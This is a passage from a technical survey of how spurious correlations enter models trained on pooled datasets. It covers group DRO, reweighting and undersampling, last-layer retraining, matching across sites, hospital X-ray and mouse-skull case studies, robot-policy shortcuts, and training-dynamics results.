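2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), then divide all the weights by their sum.
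3. Move θ by −η_θ q_g ∇ℓ.

The step sizes η_q and η_θ control how fast the weights and the parameters change. With four subgroups weighted 0.25 each and η_q = 0.1, a loss of 2 on one subgroup raises its weight to 0.29 and lowers the others to 0.24 each. Like reweighting, group DRO requires a subgroup label for every training example.

Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods on three benchmarks that later papers have used ever since. Waterbirds pastes photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom are blond men. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy:

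| Benchmark | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0%, 63.7% | 95.1%, 88.0% | 93.5%, 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9%, 47.8% | 92.9%, 83.3% | 92.9%, 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8%, 66.4% | 81.2%, 64.8% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst subgroup by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Reweighting came close to group DRO on the image datasets but did worse than ERM on MultiNLI, where it seems to have overemphasised the rarest subgroup at the expense of others. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights can match group DRO's solution. For a non-convex loss, such as a neural network's, there may be no such weights.

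### Networks that fit every training example

Those results depended on stopping the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. With ordinary settings, a network trained on CelebA reached almost 100% training accuracy in every subgroup, and group DRO's worst-group test accuracy was 41.1%, the same as ERM's. When every training example has almost no loss, group DRO has little loss left to reduce in the worst subgroup. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised group DRO's worst-group test accuracy to 86.7%, while ERM with the same penalty got 37.8%.

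Reweighting has a related problem, which Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) analysed in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. When a linear classifier can fit every example, long training with logistic loss leads to the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Reweighting the examples doesn't change that classifier. In their experiments on CelebA, widening a network trained with reweighting lowered its average error but raised its worst-group error from 25.6% to more than 60%.

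Their explanation, like Qiao and Low's, is that training favours the solution that must memorise fewer examples. In the hospital pool, a network that relies on the hospital must memorise 100 exceptions. One that relies on the lungs, with 84% accuracy, must memorise 160, so training favours the hospital rule. Reweighting changes neither count. After undersampling to 200 images, the hospital rule still has 100 exceptions, but the lung rule has only 32. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) later proved that discarding data lowers the worst-group error of a max-margin classifier when the features have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

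None of this makes reweighting useless in large networks, because engineers can stop training early. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, gave each method 50 random settings on the same three benchmarks and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. These are the worst-group accuracies, averaged over the four:

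| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% |
| Undersampling by label only | 69.6% |
| Reweighting by label only | 76.2% |
| Reweighting by subgroup | 78.4% |
| Undersampling by subgroup | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three benchmarks, undersampling by subgroup averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, and undersampling was about seven times faster. Subgroup labels mattered most for choosing the settings. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, every method's accuracy on the worst subgroup fell by 10 to 24 points. DomainBed's comparison of selection rules had shown much the same weakness.

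### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on Waterbirds with ERM and then tested them on birds against plain grey:

| Training images whose background matches the bird | Worst group, normal backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
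|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds could recognise the birds when the background was removed. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which surely helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on simpler images without pretraining. The exception was when the core feature was much harder to learn than a shortcut that always predicted the correct label.

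Deep feature reweighting (DFR) freezes the network and fits a new last layer to a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each subgroup. It therefore needs no subgroup labels for the main training data. Later researchers reported gains even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set, which suggested that retraining itself helped.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the size of the minority subgroups from 5% to 100% of the majority's, separately in the main training set and in the held-out set used for retraining. Retraining generally helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. It also gave worst-group accuracy close to that of a whole network trained with ERM at the same balance. Most of DFR's benefit therefore comes from balancing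 the data, which it does with far fewer labelled examples and much less computation.

### Fewer labels and imperfect balance

Recent comparisons disagree about which method works best. In results that Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) collected for *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, DFR has higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO on Waterbirds (92.1% against 90.7%) but lower on CelebA (86.9% against 89.3%). *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO usually corrected more than DFR but took longer to train, and that two other correction methods generally beat both. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) reports that undersampling, reweighting and group DRO all clearly improve on ERM, though the method it proposes, which is applied after ordinary training, often does better.

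Getting the subgroup labels is the harder problem. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that a tiny subgroup represents its population poorly no matter how much weight it gets, and that each additional spurious relation splits the subgroups further. *When More is Less* found that balancing did not always help on chest X-rays.

Many newer methods use a model's mistakes in place of subgroup labels. Suppose a network follows a shortcut 98% of the time, and the shortcut is right for 95% of the images. By Garg and colleagues' formula, the minority subgroups then make up 5% of the images but about 72% of the errors. Just Train Twice, an earlier method, therefore trains one network briefly and gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong when training a second. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) freezes the network,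 as DFR does, then adjusts the features of some training examples so that a last layer trained on them does better on the hardest held-out images. It needs no subgroup labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives every example its own weight and uses subgroup labels only in the validation set. It matched or beat several methods that use subgroup labels for all the training data.

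| Method | Subgroup labels for training data | Subgroup labels for held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Undersampling or reweighting by subgroup | Every example | To choose settings |
| Group DRO | Every example | To choose settings |
| Just Train Twice | None | To choose settings |
| DFR | None | To retrain and choose settings |

Exact balance may not be necessary either. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, analysed a model much like the two-feature one but with less noisy features. They calculated the average accuracy over the four subgroups for 117,649 mixtures. Exact balance gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixtures gave more than 91.8%.

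Pan and colleagues also calculate which change in the mixture would raise that average fastest. On an artificial version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 37.6% with the original data and 36.6% when rare examples were repeated until the subgroups were equal in size. Repeating them to reach the calculated mixture raised it to 54.1%. They also report gains from undersampling, but one of those results can't be right as printed, because its worst-group accuracy (83.7%) is higher than its average over the subgroups (77.7%).

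### Matching across sites

Balancing changes the proportions of known subgroups, while matching selects datasets by how typical their data are. *Beyond Pooling* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of matching that represents each dataset by its mean in feature space. The procedure keeps every dataset whose mean lies within a distance τ of a central point, moves that point to the mean of the data it has kept, and repeats until the point settles. It drops the other datasets entirely.

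Their theorems compare matching with pooling everything and with subsampling, which here means taking a few examples from each of several randomly drawn datasets. They assume that the datasets' means scatter around the target population's mean with covariance Σ, and that examples within each dataset have variance σ², as in the target. With unlimited datasets, all three methods find the right mean. Pooling and subsampling keep the extra spread Σ, whereas matching is supposed to remove it if its central point converges to the target's mean.

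With a fixed τ, the removal is only approximate because the remaining datasets still differ a little. For example, if the means follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and σ² is also 1, the pooled data have variance 2. Matching with τ = 0.5 reduces the variance to 1.08 but discards 62% of the datasets.

Another theorem covers adding one dataset to a finite pool. If the new dataset is distant enough, it can pull the pooled mean away from the target by any amount. Under subsampling, the upper bound on this harm shrinks only as more datasets are drawn at each step. Matching excludes a distant dataset, and the possible harm from one within τ shrinks as the matched set grows.

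These guarantees concern the average input and don't directly cover how inputs relate to labels. In the 90/10 example, the features average zero in both groups, so matching on those averages can't tell the groups apart. Matching separately for each label could tell them apart, but the result would be worse. The central value of β would start at 0.8, and with τ = 1 the procedure would discard the minority, the only data that show the source feature to be unreliable. A model trained on the rest would be right for 50% of the minority.

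Roy and colleagues tested matching on six medical image collections, including chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal scans. The task was to detect or outline abnormalities in a collection left out of training. In practice they matched single images instead of whole datasets, with separate central points for normal and abnormal images. Their method had the highest AUC on six of nine tasks, but four of those leads were under 0.3 points. Compared with the best competitor, it was 4.1 points ahead on chest X-rays and 4.9 behind on microscope images of tissue. Its AUC never fell as they added datasets, while the steadiest competitor's fell on three of the nine tasks. The method also includes a new loss and a way of emphasising informative features, so matching may not explain all of the improvement.

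### Whether to add a dataset at all

A hospital that has used all its own records to train a model may be able to add records from several other hospitals. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) describes this choice as a trade-off between the size of the training set and its distance from the patients the model will serve. In the paper's simplest model, the combined set's distance is the average of its sources' distances, weighted by the number of examples from each. If 1,500 local records are at distance 0.1 from future patients and 1,500 borrowed records are at 0.5, the combined set is at 0.3.

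By standard measures of distance between distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a mixture can be closer to the target than the average distance of its parts. Shen and colleagues prove that adding a new source still increases the distance if the source is far enough from the target, compared with the combined set, to outweigh this benefit of mixing. A greater distance raises an upper limit on the error, though the error may fall.

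They tested this on 12 American hospitals, using the first 24 hours of data from 1,500 intensive-care stays at each to predict deaths. Adding hospital 443's records raised the AUC of a logistic regression by 0.08 at hospital 243 and lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420. Differences in the patients' age, sex, race and death rates did not significantly predict which hospitals' data would transfer well.

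A simple classifier was a better guide. The engineer trains it to distinguish the candidate hospital's records from the local ones, then scores the candidate by the average probability of "candidate" that the classifier assigns to the candidate's records. A score near 0.5 means the two sets of records are hard to tell apart, and a score near 1 means they are very different. The rule of thumb is to add the hospitals with the lowest scores first. Across all pairs of hospitals, the score had a correlation of −0.30 with how well a model trained at one hospital worked at the other, so it accounts for only about 9% of the variation in performance.

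For hospital 199, training on the local records alone gave an AUC of 0.842. Adding the three closest hospitals raised it to 0.855, adding the three furthest lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture of all the others left it unchanged. A neural network was less sensitive to the added data, and at hospital 443 even adding the three furthest hospitals improved its performance slightly.

The rule applies when a model will serve one known hospital. An engineer who wants a model for unfamiliar hospitals has a reason to include dissimilar ones, since similar hospitals are likely to share the same spurious correlations. A better AUC also doesn't guarantee better accuracy for every subgroup. When Shen and colleagues added data from the three closest hospitals, worst-group accuracy rose from 58% to 83% at hospital 443 but fell from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. They attribute the difference to the small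 number of patients in some subgroups.

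## When a spurious relation enters the shared parameters

Added data can help some patients and harm others, partly because of how a relation that varies between datasets affects the shared parameters. The two-feature model shows exactly how much weight pooled training gives to such a relation.

### The weight on the source feature

Let m be the average of β, the strength of the source feature, over all the examples in the pool, and q the average of β². For the core feature c, the source feature s and the label y, E[c²] = 2, E[s²] = q + 1, E[cy] = 1, and both E[cs] and E[sy] equal m. The least-squares equations from the 90/10 example, with weight a on the core feature and b on the source feature, then become:

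2a + mb = 1

ma + (q + 1)b = m

The solution is

a = (q + 1 − m²) / (2(q + 1) − m²)

b = m / (2(q + 1) − m²)

The denominator is always positive, because q is never smaller than m². The source feature therefore gets zero weight only if m is zero, which requires the relation to cancel out over the pool, not just vary between datasets. Because m is an average over examples, one large hospital can outweigh several small ones.

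The log loss gives the same condition. If a model uses only the core feature, the slope of its loss with respect to b is −m times a positive number, so putting some weight on the source feature lowers the loss unless m is zero.

Suppose β is 1 for half the examples and 0.5 for the rest. Then m is 0.75, q is 0.625, and the weights are about 0.395 and 0.279. The model is right 92% of the time in the training dataset where β is 1 and 87% of the time in the one where β is 0.5, compared with 84% for the core feature alone. In a new dataset where β is −2, it is right only 37% of the time, and the engineer could not have predicted this from the training results.

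More variation between the datasets does reduce the damage. Since q − m² is the variance of β, the ratio b/a equals m divided by 1 plus that variance. In each pool below, β averages 0.75:

| β in the two halves of the pool | Variance of β | b/a | Accuracy where β = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 37% |
| 2 and −0.5 | 1.56 | 0.29 | 65% |
| 3 and −1.5 | 5.06 | 0.12 | 77% |
| Core feature alone | – | 0 | 84% |

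If the noise in the core feature has variance σ² instead of 1, the ratio becomes σ²m / (1 + Var(β)). Doubling σ² doubles the relative weight on the source feature. If the core feature has no noise, the source feature gets no weight, however large m is. This fits Grunenwald and colleagues' results on news articles, where ERM worked despite a planted shortcut until they flipped a quarter of the labels.

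A correlation between the core and source features is therefore not harmful by itself. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, prove a result that favours pooled training when the target's expected value is a function of a simple feature plus a function of a complex one. If the model can represent both functions, and a further technical condition holds, ERM learns the simple function so accurately that a large shift in the simple feature adds little error. In the most favourable case, a correlation between the two features in the training data does no harm. They also found that neural networks were generally more robust to shifts in simpler features, and suggest that this may be why ERM is so hard to outperform.

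But their theorem assumes that only the inputs shift, so the correct prediction for a given pair of features must stay the same. In the two-feature model, that prediction changes whenever β does. The advantage of learning a simple feature accurately becomes a liability when the feature's meaning changes.

Real classifiers retain relations from individual datasets. In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly text classifiers associate keywords with classes by comparing a model's internal vector for each word with its vector for each class. They trained one model on all the datasets in a group and another with one dataset left out, subtracted the second model's scores from the first's, and correlated the difference with the scores of models trained on single datasets. The correlation was always higher for the omitted dataset than for any mismatched one, so a single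 threshold separated matched from mismatched pairs perfectly. The scores also include sound associations, such as "furious" with anger, so not every relation a classifier retains from a dataset is spurious.

### A relation that pooling creates

In the two-feature model, the source feature is related to the label within at least some of the datasets. Pooling can also create a relation that exists in none of them. For example, all patients in a single hospital share the same hospital identity, so it can't help predict which of them are ill. If an engineer combines data from two hospitals with different rates of disease, knowing which hospital a patient comes from does help predict whether that patient is ill.

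*When More is Less* reports a pneumonia rate of 6.82% in the MIMIC data and 1.31% in the NIH data. MIMIC supplies 68% of the roughly 356,000 pooled images but 92% of the pneumonia cases, and the odds of pneumonia are 5.5 times as high for a MIMIC image as for an NIH image. If the two hospitals contributed equal numbers of images, the covariance between disease (1 or 0) and hospital (+1 or −1) would be half the difference between their pneumonia rates.

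A network can identify the hospital an image came from without being given its name. In the same study, networks trained to identify the source could separate images in MIMIC and CheXpert from those in the NIH data and PadChest 99.6% of the time, using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of each image. Networks trained only to detect disease also encoded the source in their internal features. A linear classifier using those features identified the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals absent from the networks' training data, but the same features gave only 70–80% accuracy on the disease.

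The main experiment tested whether adding data from a second hospital helps. The researchers used four collections and nine labels. Eight labels were specific findings or "no finding", and the ninth meant any disease. For each label and each ordered pair of hospitals, they trained one network on the first hospital's data and another on data from both, then tested both networks on new patients from the two hospitals. This favours pooling, because the added data come from one of the hospitals in the test. Each test had four subgroups, the diseased and healthy patients of each hospital. Adding the second hospital's data nevertheless lowered accuracy on the worst subgroup in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%.

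| Training data, compared with one hospital alone | Share of comparisons in which worst-group accuracy fell |
|---|---|
| Both hospitals | 43% |
| Both hospitals, cut to the size of one | 51% |
| Both hospitals, disease rates balanced | 27% |
| Both hospitals, balanced and cut to the size of one | 16% |

When the total number of images was held constant, pooling hurt slightly more often than it helped. Some of the benefit in the first row therefore comes from having more images.

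Worst-group accuracy can fall even if a network doesn't use the hospital as a clue. Adding a hospital with few cases can make any network less likely to diagnose disease, which lowers accuracy on diseased patients at every hospital. These networks already missed most diseased patients in the worst subgroup, with a median worst-group accuracy of only 16% for pneumonia. The researchers therefore considered a rule that labels every patient ill at the hospital with more disease and every patient healthy at the other. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, pooling raised accuracy on the patients this rule gets right and lowered it on those it gets wrong. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a clue, since a general drop in diagnoses would not be expected to divide the patients this way.

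The harm also depended on the disease. Adding a hospital almost always improved worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), even though its frequency also varies greatly between hospitals. Improvements were rare for pneumonia, which is harder to detect. The σ² term in the two-feature model predicts this pattern, but the researchers warn that other differences, such as inconsistent labelling, could explain it. For most diseases, the outcome was worse when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one.

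The study balanced the disease rates by discarding healthy patients from the hospital where disease was rarer. This improved on the unbalanced pool in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, but only 33 of those 45 then did better than training on a single hospital. Where pooling had helped, balancing made results worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it threw away data. Reweighting, which the study didn't test, would keep all the data.

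Balancing can also fail because the hospital may still be informative in combination with the image, even though it is no longer a useful clue on its own. Suppose a faint haze can come either from disease or from one hospital's scanner. Even when both hospitals have the same disease rate, haze is stronger evidence of disease in an image from the other hospital. A model that learns this is correct for these two hospitals, but what it has learned about their scanners may not apply to a third.

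### When each label comes from one source

Disease rates differ between hospitals, but each hospital has both healthy and diseased patients. Some scientific collections lack this overlap because each contributing study examined only one or two conditions. In *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, Schuler and Schuler (2026) examined one such collection, a public set of 5,814 mouse skull scans from 23 studies. They trained one network to separate mutants from controls and another to identify which of 16 genes or genetic elements had been altered in a mutant. Both networks scored about 85% or slightly higher on scans not used in training.

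For the first task, a classifier given only the name of the study reached 87.4% accuracy, against 87.2% for the network. Most controls came from four studies that surveyed natural variation and contributed no mutants, while other studies contributed only mutants, so the classifier could often get the right answer from the study's name alone.

The network's errors also depended on the type of study. It mistook 4% of the controls from the survey studies for mutants, but 68% of the controls from studies that also supplied mutants. Its AUC was 0.927 overall, but 0.992 on scans from studies with only one of the two groups and 0.729 on scans from studies with both.

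Gene labels overlapped even less, since each came from a single study. A classifier given the study, strain, sex, age group and other recorded details, but no image, identified the gene 72.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the network. Six of the network's 20 errors confused members of one gene family, the Sprouty genes, and five involved genetic elements that act on the same region. One laboratory had studied the Sprouty genes together and another the related elements, so a network that recognised only the laboratory would make the same mistakes. The mistakes therefore don't show that the network had found real similarities in skull shape, even though they follow biological relationships.

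Schuler and Schuler propose six checks, which need only the model's predictions and a record of each sample's provenance (where it came from and how it was obtained):

| Check | Result for the skulls | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Tabulate labels against sources | Every gene label came from one study | Whether the model exploits the overlap |
| Predict the label from provenance alone | 87.4% for mutant or control, 72.0% for gene | How much of the network's own accuracy comes from provenance |
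| Measure performance within each source | 32% of controls recognised in studies with both groups | Whether the remaining signal is the intended biology |
| See whether predictions stay within the sample's source | 98.8% of the predicted probability went to genes from the right study | Whether the model recognises the source; one that knew the biology would do the same |
| Compare the errors with the other labels in that source | 18 of 20 errors fell on a gene from the same study and strain, against 2.2 expected by chance | Whether those errors reflect skull shape |
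| See whether error patterns recur in validation and test data | Several reversed direction | Whether a recurring pattern would hold in independent data |

None of the checks is new on its own, and Schuler and Schuler set no threshold for when the overlap is too great to ignore. The second check is the easiest to overinterpret. Two classifiers can have the same accuracy for different reasons, so the fact that the network is only as accurate as a prediction from the study's name doesn't prove that it relied on recognising the study. But it does mean that 87% accuracy is no evidence that the network had learned to distinguish mutant skulls by their appearance.

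To find out how much the network could learn about skulls, they built a smaller set of 924 scans with equal numbers of mutants and controls within each combination of study, strain, age group and sex. In this set, recorded provenance predicted the label no better than chance. A network retrained on it still reached an average AUC of 0.77–0.79 within those combinations. The remaining signal might be anatomy, or it might come from differences between scanning sessions, which the collection doesn't record.

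When they held out each study in turn, the mean AUC fell to 0.63–0.65. In most studies, the mutants' skulls were smaller than the controls' or about the same size, but in the study of the gene *Shh*, they were larger. The network separated the *Shh* mutants from their controls when that study was in its training data. When the study was held out, the network did no better than chance, and sometimes worse, as if it had learned that small skulls mean mutation. This corresponds to the reversed β in the two-feature model, with skull size as the source feature.

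Changing the training method can't fix the problem with the gene labels. An invariance penalty or a split into common and specific weights has to compare the same label across datasets, and here each label occurs in only one dataset. Schuler and Schuler ask contributors to supply about as many controls as cases, and curators to publish a table showing how labels and sources overlap.

### Diversity within datasets and overlap between them

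Between these extremes, the strength of the link between source and label depends on how varied each dataset is and how much the datasets overlap. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this. A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. Developers train many of them on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million recordings made by different laboratories. Only 165 of its 182,158 tasks occur in more than one dataset. When Xing and colleagues instructed three such policies to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three reached for a can of coke instead, a task found only in another part of the pool.

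Let u be a factor that should determine the action, such as the task, and v one that should not, such as the camera's viewpoint. Their entropies, H(u) and H(v), are the average numbers of bits needed to specify them. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits that one gives about the other. Xing and colleagues consider two datasets of equal size with no tasks or viewpoints in common, and assume that task and viewpoint are independent within each dataset. The link between the factors then follows in three steps:

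1. Specifying the task takes one bit for the dataset, plus the average entropy of tasks within a dataset. So H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2, and likewise for H(v).
2. The viewpoint reveals the dataset, which is worth one bit of information about the task. It reveals nothing further, because the two factors are independent within each dataset. So I(u, v) = 1.
3. Normalised mutual information is 2I(u, v)/(H(u) + H(v)). Writing C for the sum of the four entropies within the datasets, this is 2/(2 + C/2), or 4/(C + 4).

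If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task completely. With two equally common tasks and viewpoints in each dataset, C is 4 and the result is 0.5. With ten of each, the result is 0.23. The unnormalised mutual information is one bit in every case, because the viewpoint always identifies the dataset. Knowing the dataset is less useful when the dataset is more diverse, since a dataset with ten tasks still leaves ten possibilities.

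Sharing tasks or viewpoints between datasets can weaken the link, but Xing and colleagues' formula for this case can give too low a bound. Its upper bound is zero whenever both datasets contain all the same values, even in very different proportions. Suppose both datasets include the same two tasks and two viewpoints. In one dataset, 90% of the recordings show the first task and 90% use the first viewpoint; in the other, both figures are 10%. The factors are independent within each dataset, but their normalised mutual information in the pool is 0.32. The same problem applies to hospitals, which all have healthy and diseased patients but in different proportions. Overlap removes the relation only if at least one of the two factors has the same frequencies in both datasets.

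Xing and colleagues tested the effects of diversity and distance with a simulated robot arm that had to place a bowl on a plate. They trained policies on two datasets, each with its own range of viewpoints and starting positions for the bowl, then tested them with the viewpoints from one dataset and the bowl positions from the other. Widening the range of viewpoints within each dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced reliance on the viewpoint in all three policies tested. One of them, π₀, had relied on the viewpoint despite extensive earlier training on other robot data. More bowl positions also helped the two policies that received written instructions, but not the one that worked from images alone.

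They chose the viewpoints to find the range in which each policy's behaviour changed, so these experiments show that the effects exist but don't measure how large they usually are.

Adding diversity can also make a policy worse. When each task was given its own viewpoint, raising the number of viewpoints from two to ten, one policy's success rate in the swapped test fell to zero. The formula assumes that task and viewpoint are independent within each dataset, and this design broke that assumption. In effect, it split two datasets into ten, each with a single task.

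A test on a real robot arm shows how a small amount of shared data can help. Xing and colleagues trained π₀ on 20 demonstrations of moving one object, all filmed from the left, and 20 of moving another, all filmed from the right. They tested it by asking it to move each object with the camera on the other side. People watched the videos and gave each attempt a shortcut score of 1 if the robot clearly went for the wrong object, 0.5 if it was unclear which object it was going for, and 0 otherwise.

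| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each object from one viewpoint | 0.60 | 20% |
| Plus artificial images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |
| Plus a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |

The third object connected the two datasets, although the policy was still never trained on a demonstration, filmed from the other side, of moving either original object. With only ten attempts per condition, the percentages are rough, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

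### Which signal the model learns first

The formulas so far describe the data or the best possible fit to the data. A network may never reach that fit, and what it learns early can affect the fit it ends up with.

In a linear model that starts with zero weights, the first update to each weight is proportional to the covariance between its feature and the target. Xing and colleagues point out that this covariance grows as the viewpoints in two datasets move further apart. This is partly why the distance between datasets matters. In Open X-Embodiment, the images from different datasets are further apart than the instructions are, which may be why policies trained on it tend to follow the images instead of the instructions.

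Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give an explicit condition for a classifier. Let S be the strength of the spurious feature and K that of the core feature, where strength means how far learning from one example moves the prediction for another through that feature. Let α be the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At the start the network is undecided on average, so each example pushes on it equally hard. All of them strengthen the core relation. A share α strengthens the spurious relation, while the remaining 1 − α weakens it, which leaves a net push of 2α − 1. The network therefore learns the spurious relation faster if

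S(2α − 1) > K.

A shortcut that holds for 95% of the examples needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature for the network to learn it first, while one that holds for 60% must be five times as strong. The factor 2α − 1 is also m, the average β of a pool in which β is 1 for a share α of the examples and −1 for the others. m determines both whether the pooled solution uses the source feature and how quickly a network learns it.

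When the condition holds, predictions for the exceptions at first become less accurate than a coin toss. The proof assumes that the network is extremely wide, with separate parts for the two features, and that each feature has the same strength in every example. It covers only the beginning of training. Fazla and Hashemi also tracked an ordinary network trained on Waterbirds. For landbirds photographed on land, the network's response to the background alone settled much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

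A model that relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature early in training may not do so later. When the core feature predicts the label perfectly, the two-feature model's best fit gives the shortcut no weight, so any reliance on it comes from the training process or from having too few examples. Barsbey and colleagues mostly studied such cases. In one of their datasets, each image shows two digits, and the label is the dimmer one. The brighter digit matches the label in 97.5% of the training images.

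They found that networks trained with larger learning rates, and so larger steps, relied less on shortcuts and did better when the shortcuts stopped working. This held across several kinds of network, dataset and optimiser. The explanation they favour is that a network trained with large steps makes very confident mistakes on training examples where the shortcut fails, and these mistakes produce much larger corrections than the examples it already gets right.

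### Training on one dataset at a time

Ordinary pooled training shuffles the datasets together, so each step averages over several of them. Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, proved that, in one setting, the spurious relation enters the shared parameters because of this averaging. Their setting is matrix sensing, in which a model has to recover a hidden matrix from weighted sums of its entries. Each dataset's matrix is the sum of an invariant part and a spurious part. The strength of the spurious part varies between datasets and has a nonzero average.

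They compared two ways of training the same model. When each step used pooled data, the model learned the invariant part plus the average of the spurious part, as pooled least squares does when m isn't zero. When each step was large and used data from a single dataset, drawn at random for that step, the model recovered the invariant part with almost none of the spurious part.

The difference arises because the model stores its estimate as a matrix U times its own transpose. Each step then multiplies what the model has learned so far, instead of adding to it. While a component of U is still small, a step of size η multiplies it by about 1 + ηξ, where ξ is the strength of the matching signal in the data for that step. Suppose the invariant signal has strength 1 in both datasets, and the spurious signal has strength 9 in one and −7 in the other, which also averages 1. After two steps, one on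 each dataset, the components have grown or shrunk by these factors:

| Training | Invariant component | Spurious component |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, η = 0.05 | 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.10 | 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.10 |
| One dataset per step, η = 0.05 | 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.10 | 1.45 × 0.65 = 0.94 |
| One dataset per step, η = 0.01 | 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.02 | 1.09 × 0.93 = 1.01 |

A gain of 45% followed by a loss of 35% is a net loss, so the spurious component shrinks even though its average strength equals that of the invariant component. With small steps, the swings are too small to have this effect, and both components grow.

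The proof needs several assumptions:

- The invariant and spurious parts are almost at right angles to each other.
- The strength of the spurious part varies a great deal compared with its average.
- The step size is large enough for the swings to matter but small enough to keep training stable.
- Training starts from very small values and stops after a limited number of steps.
- Each step uses enough measurements to represent its dataset well.

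The second and third assumptions are very demanding as stated. With the theorem's constants, a suitable step size exists only if the spurious signal in some dataset is more than 1,500 times as strong as the invariant one. But in Xu and colleagues' simulations, the spurious part dropped out once its strengths in the two datasets were only about −4 and 6, so the constants are probably loose.

The effect requires a model that multiplies parameters together. In the two-feature model, training adjusts the weights a and b directly. Steps on one dataset at a time would make these weights fluctuate, but their long-run average would still be the pooled solution. Deep networks do multiply parameters across layers, and Xu and colleagues extend the result to a two-layer network that squares its intermediate values. None of these studies shows that the result holds for a network trained on X-rays from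 several hospitals.

### The conditions and their evidence

The following conditions make a spurious relation more likely to enter the shared parameters. They need not all hold at once, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

- **The relation does not cancel out over the pool.** The least-squares derivation proves this for the two-feature model, and Xu and colleagues' theorem on pooled training agrees.
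- **The core features leave part of the label unexplained.** This also follows from the derivation. The contrast between pneumonia and enlarged hearts in *When More is Less* fits it but has other possible explanations.
- **Label frequencies differ between sources that the model can recognise.** The X-ray comparisons support this directly, and the skull scans show the extreme case.
- **Each dataset is narrow and has little in common with the others.** Xing and colleagues derived this for two datasets without overlap and confirmed it in small robot experiments.
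- **The spurious signal is faster to learn.** Fazla and Hashemi proved when this happens, but only for the start of training in a simplified network.
- **Each training step averages over the datasets, or the steps are small.** The proof by Xu and colleagues covers matrix sensing. For step size alone, Barsbey and colleagues provide experimental support in ordinary networks.

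## How many datasets it takes to identify the invariant part

Methods that compare datasets can keep a spurious relation out of the shared parameters only if the datasets differ enough to show that the relation is spurious. The number of datasets needed depends on how many features change, how they change, and how strictly the method tests for invariance.

### General position

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for IRM in linear models. They assume that the label is a weighted sum of hidden core features plus noise independent of them. The model receives d inputs, each a linear mixture of the core features and other features, and IRM learns a representation that keeps r linearly independent combinations of these inputs. If there are more than d − r + d/r training datasets, they lie in "linear general position", and the same classifier on top of the representation is best in all of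 them, then that classifier is also best in every new dataset of the same kind.

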